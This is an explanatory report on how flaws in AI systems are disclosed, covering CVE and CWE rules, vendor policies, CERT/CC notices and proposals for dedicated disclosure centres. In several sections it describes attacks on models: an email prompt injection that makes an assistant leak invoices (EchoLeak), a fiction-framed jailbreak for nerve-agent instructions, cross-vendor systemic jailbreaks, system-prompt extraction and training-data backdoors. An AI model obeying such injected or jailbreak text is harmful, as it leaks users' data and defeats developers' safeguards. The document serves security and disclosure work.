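# Separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI vulnerabilities: proposals and trade-offs

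## How are software flaws reported, and what is different about flaws in AI?

AI flaw disclosure means reporting a flaw in an AI system to the people who can fix it and, usually later, to the public. Most of its practices come from software security, where researchers have reported bugs to manufacturers under shared conventions for about thirty years. Several groups now want separate arrangements for AI. One proposal is a disclosure centre, which would receive reports about AI systems and pass them to every developer affected. Another is an AI-specific bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in AI models and products.

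How much separate disclosure centres or bug bounties would add depends partly on how far AI flaws differ from ordinary software bugs, and specialists disagree about that. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) call for a dedicated process modelled on the one in security, because they think the existing process could not handle the range of AI problems without substantial changes. The web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) treats AI as one more new technology to which the existing process will have to adapt. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988.

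The term "flaw" has no settled definition yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A vulnerability, in the software security sense, is a flaw that allows a breach of a security policy. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach has already happened. Cattell and colleagues instead define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under their definition, the less a developer documents, the less behaviour can count as a flaw, so they also demand fuller documentation. This section uses the broader definition from *FLARE-AI*.

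### One software bug, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed image can make a photo editor run code of the researcher's choosing. The researcher is the finder, and the company that makes the editor is the vendor. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the vendor privately, and both wait to publish until the vendor has had time to fix the program. The argument for waiting is that a public warning without a fix helps attackers more than users. Publishing eventually gives users more reason to install the update promptly.

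The finder first looks for the vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy, a public page that sets out what outsiders may test, where to send reports and what to expect in return. A good policy includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the rules. The most recent official guidance on what should happen next is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies advise vendors to acknowledge a report within a fixed time, such as two to three business days, and to keep vulnerability reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may undervalue them or disclose them by accident.

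Next comes triage, in which the vendor's staff check that the malformed image does what the finder described, work out which versions it affects and decide how urgent the repair is. Engineers then write a fix, which the vendor ideally sends to the finder to test against the same image. The case stays under embargo, an agreed period of silence, until publication. The length of the embargo is negotiable, but the agencies caution against long ones because an attacker may discover the same bug independently and each additional person who knows about it could leak it.

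When the fix is nearly ready, the bug needs an identifier. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program runs a public catalogue in which each software vulnerability has one identifier, a CVE ID, so that a hospital's IT department and a maker of scanning tools can be sure they are discussing the same bug. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within a defined scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best gets the first opportunity to assign an ID, and in many cases that CNA is the vendor itself. The vendor then publishes an advisory with the affected versions, the cause, the remedy, the CVE ID and, if the finder agrees, the finder's name. The case is then over for customers who install the update.

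An advisory normally also includes a severity score, most often from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a bug's potential technical impact and likelihood of exploitation into a number from 0 to 10. An organisation with several hundred unpatched bugs can use the scores to rank them, but only roughly, because the basic score doesn't account for where a particular customer runs the software.

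In a bug bounty, the vendor or a platform it hires pays for valid reports within a stated scope, which gives skilled people a reason to examine the vendor's product and report what they find. CISA and its partners list bounties as an option for vendors that already have a disclosure programme. They also tell vendors to check that an outside bounty platform does not use non-disclosure agreements to stop researchers from publishing.

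The photo editor's vendor and the finder could manage all this themselves. They need a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC or CISA, when the vendor does not answer, the two sides disagree, or the bug affects more than one company. If the faulty code belongs to an image library that forty other programs also use, for example, a coordinator can contact all of the vendors and try to have everyone publish on the same day. It can also put some pressure on a vendor that does not respond. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists.

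Shared components have made such cases routine. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which proposes a protocol for handling them, treats coordination among several vendors as the normal form of CVD and the single-vendor case as a simpler special case. The library bug is still fairly tractable, because the library's maintainers can write one fix for the others to adopt, and the CVE Program requires a single ID for all products that are vulnerable because they share the code.

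### Four kinds of AI flaw

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. Developers build and run models with libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and Cattell and colleagues cite CVE entries for both. A memory error in one of these libraries is in a specific part of the code, affects particular versions and can be fixed in a later one, like a bug in other software.

Prompt injection arises when a developer connects a language model to text that other people write. For example, an attacker can send an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and an assistant that summarises the inbox will read it. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attacker has stolen private data. This is clearly a security violation, even though a programmer might find no mistake in the code. It is less clear who should fix the flaw. The company that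 trained the model can make it less likely to follow instructions in incoming mail, and the company that built the assistant can require the user's approval before it sends anything.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user whose request for nerve agent instructions is refused might put the same request in a story about a chemistry teacher and get an answer. This breaks the developer's rule about what the model may produce, but no other customer loses data or access, and it is debatable whether such a rule is a security policy. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many different forbidden requests. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks straight to social media instead of reporting them privately, and they partly blame reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find.

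An AI system can also do harm without an attacker. Cattell and colleagues describe a model whose developer claims, with an independent auditor's support, that it is free of demographic bias. The model later turns out to be biased against a group that the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, the developer deserves a chance to correct the model, and the auditor should widen the tests. A software vendor and its customers have much the same needs after a security bug, but here there is no exploit to reproduce.

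When an AI tool finds a flaw in ordinary software, such as a browser, the flaw goes through the process described above, just as if a person had found it. These discoveries matter here because they fill the same inboxes. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that the volume of these disclosures was overwhelming maintainers. The legal briefing *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a US government scheme that takes in and de-duplicates the reports.

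### Where the usual process strains

A bug in PyTorch can go through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) with little change to the process. The other kinds of flaw fit less well, though not every difficulty is unique to AI. In *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, CERT/CC finds that many of the problems it listed after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015 recur in AI: systems that outsiders cannot inspect, poor tools for analysing them, and vendors who have never handled a report. Some of the difficulties therefore come from newness and may ease as AI companies gain practice, while the rest come from how the systems work.

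The most basic difference is that a model's failures are probabilistic. A malformed image that crashes a photo editor does so more or less every time, whereas a chatbot may refuse a request nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. If a prompt defeats a safeguard in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, triage staff who try it twenty times have about an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and they may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who automates 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A useful report therefore has to give the success rate, the number of trials and the model's settings, none of which the finder of an ordinary bug usually needs to supply.

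Not every AI failure is worth reporting. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, and Cattell and colleagues note that even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. A repeatable method for getting past the filter is valuable because it may force the developer to change how the system operates. At the other extreme, some outputs are so bad that a single instance is a problem. People have to judge case by case where a failure falls between these extremes, without the sharp line between exploited and not exploited that software usually offers.

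CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in its early analysis *Securing AI* that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle, often failed, and served better as warnings than as practical threats. Its reasons included changing light and noisy data transmission, which can hinder attacks on a camera-based system but hardly affect somebody typing into a chatbot. Attackers can also easily repeat failed attempts, which weakens the argument further, as the arithmetic above suggests.

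CSET also observed that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, and that they cost money or reduce performance. This has held up better than its other main observation. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can add a filter for the reported wording, but a paraphrase may still get through. A broader filter may also block a toxicologist's legitimate question. Retraining changes the model itself, but it is slower and can alter behaviour that nobody had complained about. CERT/CC reports, based on its conversations with AI developers, that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

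Partial fixes complicate the embargo in particular. In the photo editor's case, the embargo ends when the update ships. When a fix is only partial, the reporter and the vendor have to agree on how much improvement is enough, and what they then publish may describe a technique that still works some of the time. CSET concluded that disclosures should prioritise mitigations over patches and address users as well as vendors. This is sensible advice for organisations that run their own models, because they can restrict what the models have access to, but ordinary chatbot users have far fewer options.

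Some flaws also transfer from one developer's system to another's. CERT/CC described an extreme example in its notice VU#425163: inputs can be crafted to make any classifier trained by gradient descent misclassify them. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC's staff could not say whom to notify, because the researchers who devised the method had not deployed it in anyone's product and there was no practical way to list every product that relied on it.

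Flaws shared by a handful of chatbots are easier to handle, since the developers are at least known. But unlike the users of the image library, rival developers whose models share a weakness may have no common code and no upstream maintainer to write a single fix, so each has to devise its own. If one developer finishes early and publishes its fix, it may give attackers a method that works on the others. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who discovers a flaw in many systems has to report it to each developer separately. Software security has a similar problem when a weakness in a common specification affects many independently written programs, but CVD's established methods work best when somebody is responsible for the shared part.

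Most widely used models run on their developers' servers, which makes fixes easier to deploy but flaws harder to verify. A developer can change a hosted model for all its users at once, without waiting for customers to install an update. But outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using or when it changed. Cattell and colleagues note that once the developer has acted, the finder can no longer reproduce the problem. The finder may then be unable to show that the flaw ever existed, and a developer who changed the model for unrelated reasons may, in good faith, fail to confirm the report.

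Flaw reports often omit details that developers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, which determines the relevant law. Most of the reporting forms the team examined collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A system that adapts to each user may also have a flaw that appears for only one person. When developers release a model for download, anyone with a copy can test it at leisure, but the developer cannot update copies already in circulation.

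Finally, many of the harms people want to report are not security violations. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning who can read data, who can alter it and whether the system keeps working. It also instructs CNAs that behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. A hiring model that marks down older applicants may affect none of the three. A severity score based on technical impact and ease of exploitation is of little use in such a case, and AI developers and researchers have not agreed on a common classification of harms to use instead. Security also lacked common standards at first. CVE began in 1999, but the standard lists and scores that now accompany its entries took shape only in the mid-2000s.

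Even if everyone agreed on how to classify flaws, somebody would still have to decide whether a particular report is right. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation system, in which models and human reviewers apply complex rules to posts from billions of people. An outsider can collect examples that seem damning but reflect only the expected error rate, and if the public believes the report, it loses trust in a system that works. The company can also dismiss a valid complaint by citing statistics that outsiders cannot check, which leaves users with the flaw.

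## What do the existing security channels accept, and what do they turn away?

A vendor that receives a flaw report decides whether to act on it and whether to publish a CVE ID for the flaw. Vendors can fix a flaw without publishing an ID, but then many customers never hear of it. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries that have a CVE ID, and people usually read US rules that require federal agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities as meaning those in that database. Commercial scanners also depend on CVE records, because they identify the software on a machine and look up its version in those records. A security team that relies on these tools will miss even a serious flaw if it has no ID.

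In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues describe these dependencies and ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning also received CVE IDs. The four authors worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, so they knew the existing process firsthand.

### A thought experiment from 2020

"On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems" follows two examples through the six stages of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. The first is VU#425163, CERT/CC's notice about a flaw in a mathematical method, the use of gradient descent to train classifiers. The second is a flaw in two well-known trained image models that anyone can download, which failed to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a particular printed pattern.

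The discovery of vulnerabilities would hardly change, although academics who study attacks on machine learning would begin to count as vulnerability researchers. They had published more than 1,900 papers since 2014.

Problems start at report intake, where staff have to judge severity. Spring and colleagues tried to score the gradient-descent flaw with CVSS. In a plausible case, an attacker could exploit it over a network, automatically, without an account or any help from the user. A forced misclassification damages the system's integrity. CVSS scorers also have to assume the reasonable worst case. If the classifier steers a car, that case is a crash, so availability suffers too. The resulting score is 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubted that this score was sensible and suspected that the scale was at fault, because an algorithm has so many uses that nobody can say what its reasonable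 worst case is.

At the analysis stage, a security team must find out which of its systems contain the flaw. Few organisations list the algorithms or models inside the products they buy, and vendors may refuse to reveal them. The lack of such lists also makes coordination harder, as it did for CERT/CC with VU#425163. Spring and colleagues add that researchers who think a CVE ID reflects badly on them might stop sharing their models.

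Disclosure would conflict with custom among academics in this field, who usually publish attacks without warning the developers first. They are under pressure to publish quickly, and it is unclear whether they would agree to wait.

The response stage would depend on a fix, and neither flaw had one, so an ID for either would have stayed open for an unknown length of time. The paper suggests specific precautions against the T-shirt, such as infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern, but gives only general advice for gradient descent.

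The authors also checked the gradient-descent flaw against the CVE rules at the time, which did not strictly define a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CNAs. Read literally, the rules favoured assigning an ID, but several people at CERT/CC still preferred to call the flaw a weakness. In security jargon, a weakness is a general type of mistake, such as a buffer overflow, and a vulnerability is a particular case of it in a particular product. Weaknesses have their own catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and an entry there does not oblige anyone to patch anything.

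The analysts had practical reasons for this preference. Nobody owns gradient descent, and attackers cannot reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also have to fix any flaw with a CVE ID by a deadline, so assigning one would have directed thousands of them to fix something that nobody knew how to fix. The number of new IDs was not an obstacle, since the authors expected at most several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 that CNAs assigned in 2019. The paper ends without recommending for or against an ID.

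The CVE Program now defines a vulnerability more strictly, so the same exercise might produce a different result today. But the disagreement over weaknesses and vulnerabilities has persisted.

### The CVE Program's draft playbook

The CVE programme has had an AI Working Group since August 2024. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group was drafting a document in January 2025 to clarify when AI-related flaws should receive IDs. It surveyed its members about specific cases, and two weeks later the Board heard that the answers were "surprisingly mixed". Since even the volunteers writing the guidance disagreed, it is understandable that other CNAs are inconsistent.

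The group made slow progress. In April it told the CVE Board that it would review a first draft of its "AI Playbook" on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records, but by mid-year the Board was still waiting for a first draft, which it expected by 7 July.

The CVE Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. The draft covers prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run an attacker's code. The working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Participants called for more precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, a point that had divided CERT/CC's analysts five years earlier. The participants had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

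No final version of the playbook seems to have appeared by the summer of 2026. The CWE Program's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, published in April 2026, cites a February 2025 CVE Program blog post on AI-related IDs, but no playbook. The notes of a July 2026 CVE Program forum on AI do not mention a playbook either.

That forum was about the volume of software bugs that AI tools now find, not flaws in AI systems. Some participants said that reports had increased tenfold or more, and described delays in issuing IDs. The delays affect AI flaws too, because the same people handle both. Flaws outside every other CNA's scope go to a CNA of last resort, and the CVE Program's rules let such a CNA save effort by not notifying vendors that are not CNAs. A small AI company could therefore find a public ID for a flaw in its product that the assigning organisation never warned it about.

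According to a second-hand account in *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the working group suggested early on that a prompt injection could qualify for an ID only if it exposes personal data or hidden functions, not if it merely gets past a detector. This rule is usable because it depends on the consequence, not the technique. An email assistant that forwards invoices to a stranger would qualify, while a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent would not, even if the attacker used similar wording in both cases.

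### AI in the weakness list

The CWE list gives some support to the working group's view that most issues lie in applications. The CWE Program's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gathers 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen of them are ordinary programming mistakes that also occur in AI products, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something. The list's maintainers say that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes of this kind, but admit that they still find it hard to separate attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. The proportion is only weak evidence about where AI flaws occur, because a list that grew out of software security will describe software mistakes best.

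The other four entries are specific to AI:

- a recognition system that handles manipulated images or sounds badly
- a product that does not check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy
- a product that builds prompts in such a way that the model confuses outside text with the developer's instructions
- settings that make a generative model produce an unacceptably high rate of errors

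The CWE entry on unchecked output is wider than the CVE definition of a vulnerability because it includes breaches of a content policy. A jailbreak could plausibly count as a case of this weakness without qualifying for a CVE ID. But CWE is a vocabulary for describing weaknesses, so it does not take reports of individual flaws or notify vendors.

### Can a model have a vulnerability of its own?

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, makes the most detailed case for keeping models out of the CVE system. It sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some are bugs in the software that loads or serves a model, and the ID should go to that software. Others involve tampering with data or model files on their way to the user, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain checks. The rest are statistical properties that models share, such as memorising training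 data or misclassifying manipulated inputs, and an ID for one of these would give users no information specific to that model.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and an insecure website passes them on. The database runs them as designed, and the fault lies with the website. NVIDIA argues that a model that answers a hostile prompt is likewise doing what its training prepared it to do, and that the application should have controlled access or filtered the input.

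The comparison is weaker than it looks, because databases give a website's programmer a reliable way to keep commands and data apart, and language models do not. The CWE Program's entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, explains that a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Restricting what the model is allowed to do is well worth the application developer's effort because it limits the damage, but the model can still confuse the two.

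NVIDIA also proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get an ID. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA believes the answer to both is almost always no.

Suppose, however, that a hospital releases a model for download and users discover that it can reproduce patients' records from its training data. NVIDIA recommends query monitoring or differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can recover one person's data. But anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without monitoring, and developers usually apply differential privacy during training, which means producing new weights. The practical advice to other users would be to delete version 1 and install version 2, much as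 in an ordinary advisory, and an ID would help with that. NVIDIA could still answer no to its first question, since it regards memorisation as normal behaviour for a model, even though the patients' confidentiality has been breached.

NVIDIA allows one exception. An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a backdoor that makes an image classifier, for instance, mislabel any picture containing a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are then a specific, identifiable object with a reproducible fault, so NVIDIA accepts that an ID may be justified, although it often prefers supply-chain checks here too. It is hard to see why the attacker's intent should matter so much. Most vulnerabilities in ordinary software are accidents, and they receive IDs because users need to identify the affected versions. The same reason applies to an accidental flaw in a set of weights if it is just as specific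 and reproducible.

The better defence of NVIDIA's position is that accidental flaws are rarely that specific. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. If that alone were enough for an ID, every model would have one at release, and the IDs would not help anyone choose between models or decide what to patch.

A flaw in a model has also received an ID before, with little difficulty. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Face ID, the iPhone's face-recognition unlocking system. Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models. The ID named a product that Apple sold, and customers did not need to know which part of it had failed. NVIDIA's rule works reasonably well in such cases. It is least convincing when a developer releases only the weights, because there is no product to assign the ID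 to.

Other companies want the CVE system to accept more AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, for example, favours building new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program, though this general position is not a rule for deciding individual cases.

### What vendors decide in practice

The vendor's own policy often determines which reports are accepted. OpenAI is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products and published its assignment policy on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. OpenAI asks people to report these through dedicated channels, which now include a Safety Bug Bounty.

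A report within the policy's scope may still not lead to an ID. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to flaws in software that it distributes, such as an app on a customer's computer, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important. OpenAI does not assign IDs to misconfigurations or to fixes that only add another layer of defence.

OpenAI would accept a report of a flaw in ChatGPT's servers that exposes one customer's files to another, and it aims to acknowledge such reports within three business days. The finder could receive credit and perhaps a bounty. But the flaw would probably not get a CVE ID, so a company that follows AI flaws through CVE records would not learn about it there.

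The argument for this practice is that an ID prompts customers to install a fix, and customers cannot patch OpenAI's servers. That is reasonable, but customers may still want to check their logs, warn their own users or compare vendors' records, and they need some public notice to do so. All cloud software raises the same issue. In January 2025 the CVE Board planned to propose a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and IDs that require no action from customers.

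Other vendors do assign IDs to flaws on their servers. The best-known AI example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could make Copilot leak private data by sending the user an email, even if the user clicked on nothing. They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak suited the existing process because it had one responsible vendor and a clear loss of confidentiality. The attack used prompt injection, but Microsoft could act without first settling whether the model or the application was at fault.

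Amazon did something similar in November 2026 with Kiro Web, a hosted tool in which AI agents write software. The record describes a flaw that could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's development environment. It is one of 32 records that the CWE Program's prompt-injection entry listed in early December 2026. The flaw occurred with agents running particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. As NVIDIA would recommend, Amazon assigned the ID to Kiro Web and not to the models. Kiro Web's users do not install numbered versions, so the record instead gives the dates when the flaw affected the service, from 18 May to 30 October 2026. Amazon said that customers did not need to do anything.

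The Kiro Web record shows that the CVE format can describe flaws in a hosted AI product, even when the flaw depends on which model is chosen. OpenAI's reluctance to assign IDs to server-side flaws therefore reflects its judgment about what is useful to publish, and it could change that policy without a new kind of identifier.

Prompt injection in software that customers install themselves is simpler still. The CWE Program's entry also includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the programming platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (a confidential discussion of a bug or task). The record lists the affected versions, so an administrator can check whether to update.

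Whether a less severe flaw gets an ID can depend on which CNA decides. In November 2026 VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA, assigned an ID to a flaw in the monitoring product OpsTree REMS. A logged-in user could get the product's chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck scored the flaw 5.3 out of 10, reasoning that it exposed internal information and could help with further attacks. A CNA with OpenAI's requirement that a flaw be an important security issue might well have declined to assign an ID.

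One new CNA could make decisions about AI products more consistent. *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the CVE Program has authorised the CSAI Foundation, part of the Cloud Security Alliance, as the first CNA whose declared scope is specifically AI infrastructure. The Alliance announced this on 29 April 2026. The scope includes MCP servers, programs that connect models to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. MCP servers are applications, not models, so the new CNA adds expertise where the CVE system already works fairly well, but it does not provide a new place to report jailbreaks.

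### What the CVE catalogue contains

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, measured how many of about 128,000 published CVE records from 2021 to 2025 concern AI. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to classify the records, in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. The three categories were records unrelated to AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI, meaning threats directed at the AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from the US standards agency NIST.

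Roughly 2,000 of the records, or about 1.57%, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (about 1,340) were ordinary supply-chain vulnerabilities. About 670, or 0.52% of all records, were adversarial vulnerabilities. These disclosures have increased since 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remain poorly represented.

The totals are less certain than they look because the adversarial group is such a small part of the catalogue. If the system had wrongly put half a percent of the 128,000 records into that group, it would contain 640 errors. A second agent that criticises each decision should help, and the study recommends adding the full text of advisories and using stronger models. Still, the broad finding that ordinary software bugs outnumber attacks on AI behaviour is easier to trust than the exact count.

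The labels that CNAs apply themselves are not a dependable alternative. IBM's December 2026 record for a flaw in its IBM i operating system cites the prompt-injection weakness, but the description concerns an unsafe call to a software library and does not mention AI. This looks like a tagging error. The 32 records for prompt injection also seem low beside Maugeri's 670 adversarial records, even allowing for the wider range of attacks those cover. Many CNAs probably use a more general label or none.

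Neither count shows how many AI flaws the system turned away, because a flaw without an ID has no record. The working group's emphasis on applications has the same limitation if it is based on existing CVE records. If CNAs decline flaws in models, those records will mostly cover flaws in applications, however common flaws in models are.

### Flaws with a public notice but no ID

CERT/CC publishes its own notices, numbered with the prefix VU#. Spring and colleagues point out that some of these describe vulnerabilities outside the scope of CVE. An AI flaw without a CVE ID could therefore still be published as a CERT/CC notice.

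An early example is a flaw in Cylance's antivirus software, which used machine learning to recognise malicious programs. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a single method that made the software accept many known malicious programs as harmless. CERT/CC published a notice, but the flaw did not receive a CVE ID, probably because people expect antivirus software, like a spam filter, to miss some threats. Yet this method was repeatable, and Cylance's customers had as much reason to want a fix as they would for an ordinary bug.

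Apple's Face ID flaw received a CVE ID in the same year that the flaw in Cylance's antivirus program did not, although both products relied on a model that could be fooled to keep intruders out. The difference can be defended, because fooling Face ID gives a person direct access to somebody's phone, whereas fooling an antivirus program removes only one obstacle. But this distinction depends on the product's role in the wider system, and the CVE Program has no published AI playbook that makes it.

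CERT/CC later applied the same approach to chatbots. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) described a jailbreak in one company's product. A notice published three months later was a harder test of the approach because it covered flaws that transferred between developers.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) covers two techniques from separate finders. One worked on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and the other on seven of the same eight. Each technique worked with almost identical wording on every product it affected. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that the shared weakness increased the risk of misuse. The notice does not give a CVE ID for either.

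CERT/CC handled the case much as it would a bug in a shared software library. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its notice on 25 April. The first five developers had 50 days to respond, slightly more than the 45 days after which CISA may publish, while X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft among the vendors' responses, so it does not show whether or when the company was warned.

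DeepSeek was the only developer whose statement CERT/CC published. It had concluded that the apparent internal settings in the example were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked, and it called the technique a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the same notice names DeepSeek among the products on which it worked. Evidently, a developer that counts only leaks and broken code as vulnerabilities can be listed as "not affected" by a jailbreak that works on its chatbot.

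For the other six developers on the list, the status of both jailbreaks is "unknown". The notice says that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but does not say which ones. A customer could learn from it that the jailbreaks existed, but not which chatbots were still vulnerable.

CERT/CC accepted jailbreaks that OpenAI's later CVE policy would exclude, found contacts at rival companies, gave most of them several weeks' warning and published one account for everybody. But it could not make the developers say what they had fixed, and a new organisation with no more authority over them would have the same difficulty.

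## What would a dedicated AI disclosure centre do?

CERT/CC handled the two jailbreaks of 2025 with a process built for software bugs. Three proposals depart from that process, each further than the last. In 2021, two Stanford policy researchers proposed that officials add AI to the existing disclosure rules. A 2024 proposal gave AI flaws their own definition and added a panel to settle disputes. A 2025 proposal would create a centre to pass reports among developers.

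### Writing AI into the existing rules

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto recommended applying the disclosure policies of software security to machine learning. They were concerned with deliberate attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data, and thought too many organisations were adopting AI without knowing about these attacks.

*Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey and Grotto, 2021) recommends assuming that existing disclosure policies cover AI and, in the short run, naming AI in them anyway. Dempsey and Grotto reason that an AI model is a program, so a policy that covers a company's software should already cover its models, and separate rules would cut AI off from a system that works. But people had treated AI as outside existing law for so long that many might not realise the policies applied.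 CISA, for example, could state that AI systems fall under its directive requiring federal agencies to have disclosure policies. Government software contracts and software bills of materials, the lists of components that suppliers provide, should cover AI too.

Grotto and two colleagues had also advised NIST to treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a separate channel.

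The advice to name AI explicitly still looks sound. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% had one that mentioned AI risks, which is fewer than a third of the vendors with a policy.

Dempsey and Grotto's approach helps less with flaws that can cause harm without an attacker, such as a hiring model that marks down older applicants. It also leaves open who should pass a report from one developer to another, although Dempsey noted at the time that an exploit developed on one model may work on several.

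### Judging a model by its own documentation

Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, a flaw is behaviour that contradicts the card a developer publishes for its system, so there is no universal definition. The card covers the whole system, including any filters around the model. Its "intent" section contains a mission statement and performance measures that are as precise as possible. Its "scope" section lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

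One sample mission statement is for an image generator whose pictures are safe for children and free of demographic bias. A sample performance measure is for a malware detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs and misses 10% of malicious ones.

The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one product and not in another. If a developer releases a bare model for others to build on and warns in the model's card that it has no protections, a jailbreak of that model does not count as a flaw. If another company puts a filter in front of the same model and claims in its own card that the filter blocks dangerous answers, a jailbreak that gets past the filter does count.

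Precise performance measures make it possible to test whether a report shows more errors than expected. Suppose an outsider sends the malware detector's developer 50 malicious programs that the detector missed. If the outsider tried 1,000 malicious programs and sent only the failures, the detector missed 5%, half the 10% rate its developer states. But suppose the outsider chose 200 malicious programs at random and the detector missed 40. At the stated rate it should miss about 20, with a standard deviation of about 4 (√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2), so 40 misses are very unlikely to be due to chance.

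To report a flaw, the finder submits a set of inputs, the resulting outputs and an argument that these contradict the card. A single example is enough to file a report. The developer checks whether the examples support the finder's description and then compares the behaviour with the card. It can reject the report if the examples do not support the description, if the behaviour is consistent with the card, or if an unbiased sample would show no violation. It can also ask for more data.

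The finder can appeal against any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. Cattell and colleagues consider this a significant change from the CVE process, in which vendors often rule on reports about their own products. If a developer's defence relies on confidential data, the panel can inspect the data and work out with the developer how much the finder may see. If the data do not refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw even if the developer objects. Cattell and colleagues expect few appeals and suggest that the expert panels already planned for AI audits could hear them.

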